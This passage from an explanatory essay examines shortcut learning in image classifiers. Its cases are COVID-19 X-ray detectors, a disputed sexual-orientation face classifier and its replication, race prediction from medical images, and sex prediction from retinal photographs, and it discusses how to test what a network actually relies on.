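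They built a similar collection and trained networks on it. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive ones came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. They built a second collection from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer differences between positive and negative X-rays. Networks trained on the first collection did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish collection also did much worse on the first.

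A drop like this could have other explanations. For instance, the papers' figures may have shown more obvious cases of the disease, while many of the Spanish patients may have tested positive but had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts.

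To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made heatmaps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The researchers then trained one generator to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

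The classifiers might have ignored some of these changes. DeGrave and colleagues checked that the altered X-rays reliably changed the classifiers' predictions, but this didn't show which alteration was responsible. So they edited individual features by hand.

In one test, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported significance levels, only four raised the negative patient's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's odds more. In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays.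 This multiplied the odds by about 700.

These effects are very large, but each comes from one X-ray or one pair. The change in performance between hospitals is better evidence of how much the shortcuts mattered overall. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the team audited hundreds of networks for the 2021 journal version.

Testing at new hospitals can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had not trained on. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new ones. Shoulder position could be a shortcut in the same way, since it differed between positive and negative patients in both collections.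 DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

The external test needed COVID-19 labels to measure accuracy, and the generators needed X-rays sorted into positive and negative. But once the researchers suspected the markers, they could have swapped them in unlabelled X-rays. Lapuschkin and colleagues could have done the same with the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

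*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead of the classifier. The researchers train a "detective", a network that recognises one kind of image difference, such as sharpness, and then check whether it can distinguish positive X-rays from negative ones. Their detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. The method is useful for spotting shortcuts before training a classifier, but it needs diagnoses and reveals only shortcuts that a detective was trained to find, so a detective for sharpness would miss a difference in the position of patients' shoulders.

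The early detectors may have relied mainly on real signs of COVID-19, as originally claimed. The generators' changes to the lungs suggest that networks can learn such signs, but the reported accuracies are not evidence that these detectors mainly did so.

### Sexual orientation in face photographs

In a paper published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could predict sexual orientation from a photograph of a face. They ran 35,326 photographs from an American dating site through a network trained to recognise faces, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier gave the gay man the higher score 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. On this measure, called the AUC, guessing would give 50%, and human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

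A second classifier, which used only the positions of points on the face, could also predict sexual orientation. The outline of the face alone gave 75% for men and 63% for women. People can't easily change this outline by grooming, so Wang and Kosinski argued that the result supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed that the classifier relied on grooming, presentation and camera angle instead. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, gay men and women wore glasses more often, and young straight men were more likely to have a beard or moustache. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they could use eyeshadow alone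 to identify the lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length and lipstick, raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%.

They attributed the differences in facial outline to camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. In the averaged faces from Wang and Kosinski's data, the nostrils were more visible for straight men and lesbians, as they would be if these groups held the camera lower. The face-recognition network was supposed to ignore such differences, but another researcher had used its activations to identify whether a face was turned to the right, with 100% accuracy on 576 images.

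The survey showed that presentation could provide enough information to explain the result for women, but not that the classifier used it. The respondents were not the people in the photographs, and nobody had edited the photographs to remove eyeshadow or glasses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

### Leuner's replication

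Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) repeated Wang and Kosinski's work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites, this time from many countries. The classifier based on face recognition had an AUC of 68% for men and 77% for women, and the one based on facial points had 62% and 72%. This confirmed that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation. However, both classifiers did better for women, whereas Wang and Kosinski's had done better for men. The outline of the face, which had been among the best predictors in the original study, was now among the worst. This is a problem for a biological explanation, which should work similarly in both sets of photographs.

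Leuner then tested some of the proposed alternatives:

- **Facial hair and glasses.** Leuner retrained the classifier on men after making facial hair equally common in both groups, and then did the same for glasses. The AUC was about 67% each time, compared with 68% before.
- **Head angle.** Leuner measured how far each head tilted up or down, leaned to one side or turned. The strongest correlation with sexual orientation was 0.16.
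- **Deliberate changes.** Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed three people twice, with glasses, facial hair, makeup and camera angle changed to fit different stereotypes. None of Leuner's classifiers changed its answer for any of the three.
- **Blurring.** Leuner reduced each face to a grid of 5 × 5 coloured squares, which removes nearly all information about its features. A classifier trained on these grids still had an AUC of 63% for men and 72% for women.

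In the first test, Leuner trained a new classifier on data in which facial hair and glasses were no longer useful. It did about as well, so a classifier doesn't need those features, but the original may still have relied on them. The head-angle correlations are weak, but Leuner considered each angle separately, and a classifier could combine several weak signals. Leuner had also already discarded photographs with large up-or-down or sideways angles. The third test is the only one that changes a person's appearance, but six photographs are too few to support a general conclusion, and a score can change a lot without changing the classifier's answer.

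The classifier given blurred faces did as well as the one given facial points, even though 25 coloured squares are too coarse to measure a jaw. Colour and brightness must therefore carry much of the information in the photographs, but this doesn't establish that the other two classifiers used it.

Leuner's method of collecting the photographs suggests another explanation. All the photographs of straight people came from one dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added photographs from a site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied about 90% of the downloaded photographs of gay men and 93% of those of gay women. If the final selection had similar proportions, a photograph's source nearly determined its label, as in the COVID-19 data. The sites may have had users from different countries, with different average skin tones, or may have processed the pictures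 differently. Either difference could still be visible in 25 coloured squares. None of Leuner's four experiments compares the sites. Repeating the classification with photographs from the first site alone would have tested this explanation, though with fewer pictures.

This doesn't explain Wang and Kosinski's own result, because they used different data. Their *Author Note* lists two successful replications, Leuner's study and *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). The second paper's title attributes the signal to presentation, so a study can replicate the accuracy but attribute it to a different cause.

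Wang and Kosinski showed that a classifier could extract information about sexual orientation from photographs people had chosen to post, and could do it better than the human judges in their test. Their critics showed that grooming and camera angle were plausible sources of that information, but neither side separated facial structure from presentation. A better test would use photographs taken with the same lighting, camera position and expression, and without makeup or glasses.

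The headline figures also overstate how well such a classifier would identify gay people in the general population. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) point out that gay people are a minority, so even a small error rate among straight people produces many mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of gay people and 80% of straight people, and that 6% of people are gay, roughly the share in the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Out of 1,000 people, it would correctly label 48 as gay and wrongly label 188 as gay, so only about one in five of the people labelled gay would be gay. The danger to privacy remains, since a government or employer could act on those labels even if most of them were wrong.

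### Patient race in medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; journal version Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could recognise a patient's racial identity from medical images. The researchers could not identify the feature that made this possible.

Race was the label in this experiment, so the question was which property of the images predicted it. The answer matters for other classifiers too, because if a network trained to diagnose disease can also detect race, it could use race as a shortcut wherever the disease is more common in one group, and doctors looking at the same images might not notice.

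Later work attributes part of the result to acquisition settings, meaning how staff and machines take and process an image. These settings can predict race even though they aren't visible in anyone's anatomy. For example, if a hospital used portable machines more often for patients of one race, a network could learn to predict race by recognising images from portable machines.

As with the COVID-19 detectors, testing at more hospitals might not reveal this. If those hospitals also used portable machines more often for patients of the same race, the network would still be accurate there, and its accuracy would look like evidence of a biological difference.

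Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected imaging setting without knowing any patient's race. They can change an unlabelled X-ray's contrast or crop to match another machine's, then see whether the predicted race changes. Differences that remain after matching the settings would need another explanation. The original finding that networks can predict race still holds, but it doesn't show that the whole signal comes from the patient's body.

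### Sex in retinal photographs

In the cases so far, researchers mostly wanted to know whether a classifier was using the wrong feature. With photographs of the retina, they hoped it was using a feature that doctors had overlooked. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a man's eye from a woman's in these photographs, but a network trained on about 1.8 million images can tell them apart with an AUC of 0.97, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

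Explanations of different networks disagreed about which part of the eye mattered, and accuracy again didn't show what a network relied on. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one network that relied on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and another that relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The first network classified 86.5% of photographs correctly on data like its training data and 78.6% on an external set, so it may have learned some features specific to the original photographs.

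*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs* reports that a simple statistical model could determine sex with 77.9% accuracy from features that doctors already knew how to measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, by the same group, reports that women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval optic disc, and that one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea. These results show that people could have found some differences without a neural network, but not that the networks were using them.

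Delavari (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, describes work that went in the other direction, from a network to new features. The team trained a network to classify sex using 4,746 retinal photographs and applied methods for explaining its decisions. Bownds (2023), in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers*, reproduces the abstract of a later version, which explains what the team did next:

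1. They wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ.
2. They tested all 14 on an independent set of photographs, and nine showed significant differences.
3. They tested those nine on another new set, and five held up.

Men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and more nodes. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

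The third step was important because nearly half of the differences that had looked significant in the second step did not appear again. Five of the 14 differences passed both tests, which is very unlikely to be chance. If none of the differences were real and each test had a 5% false positive rate, we would expect only 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035 of them to pass both. The five are not entirely separate discoveries, however, because a longer network of vessels will probably also have more branches and cover more of the retina.

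The team then taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before this training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance, or than 31 people without medical expertise. Their performance then improved by 2.63 standard deviations. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that the non-experts improved as well.

This is good evidence that the differences exist and that people can learn to see them. It is weaker evidence about which features the network relies on, since it may use others instead of, or as well as, these five. To find out, the researchers could darken the area around the optic disc in a woman's photograph, or erase some of the vessels in a man's, and see whether the prediction changes. This test would need no labels, whereas checking that the differences were real required knowing each patient's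 sex.

Doctors don't need to look at a retina to learn a patient's sex, so the method's practical use is in studying things they don't already know. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns* begins to do this by training networks on patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, to look for differences in how it affects men and women. The networks classified sex about as well as, or better than, earlier ones trained on similarly small collections. The researchers suggest that diseased eyes may differ between the sexes in additional ways. Any candidate difference found with the networks would still have to pass the same kind of test on new patients.
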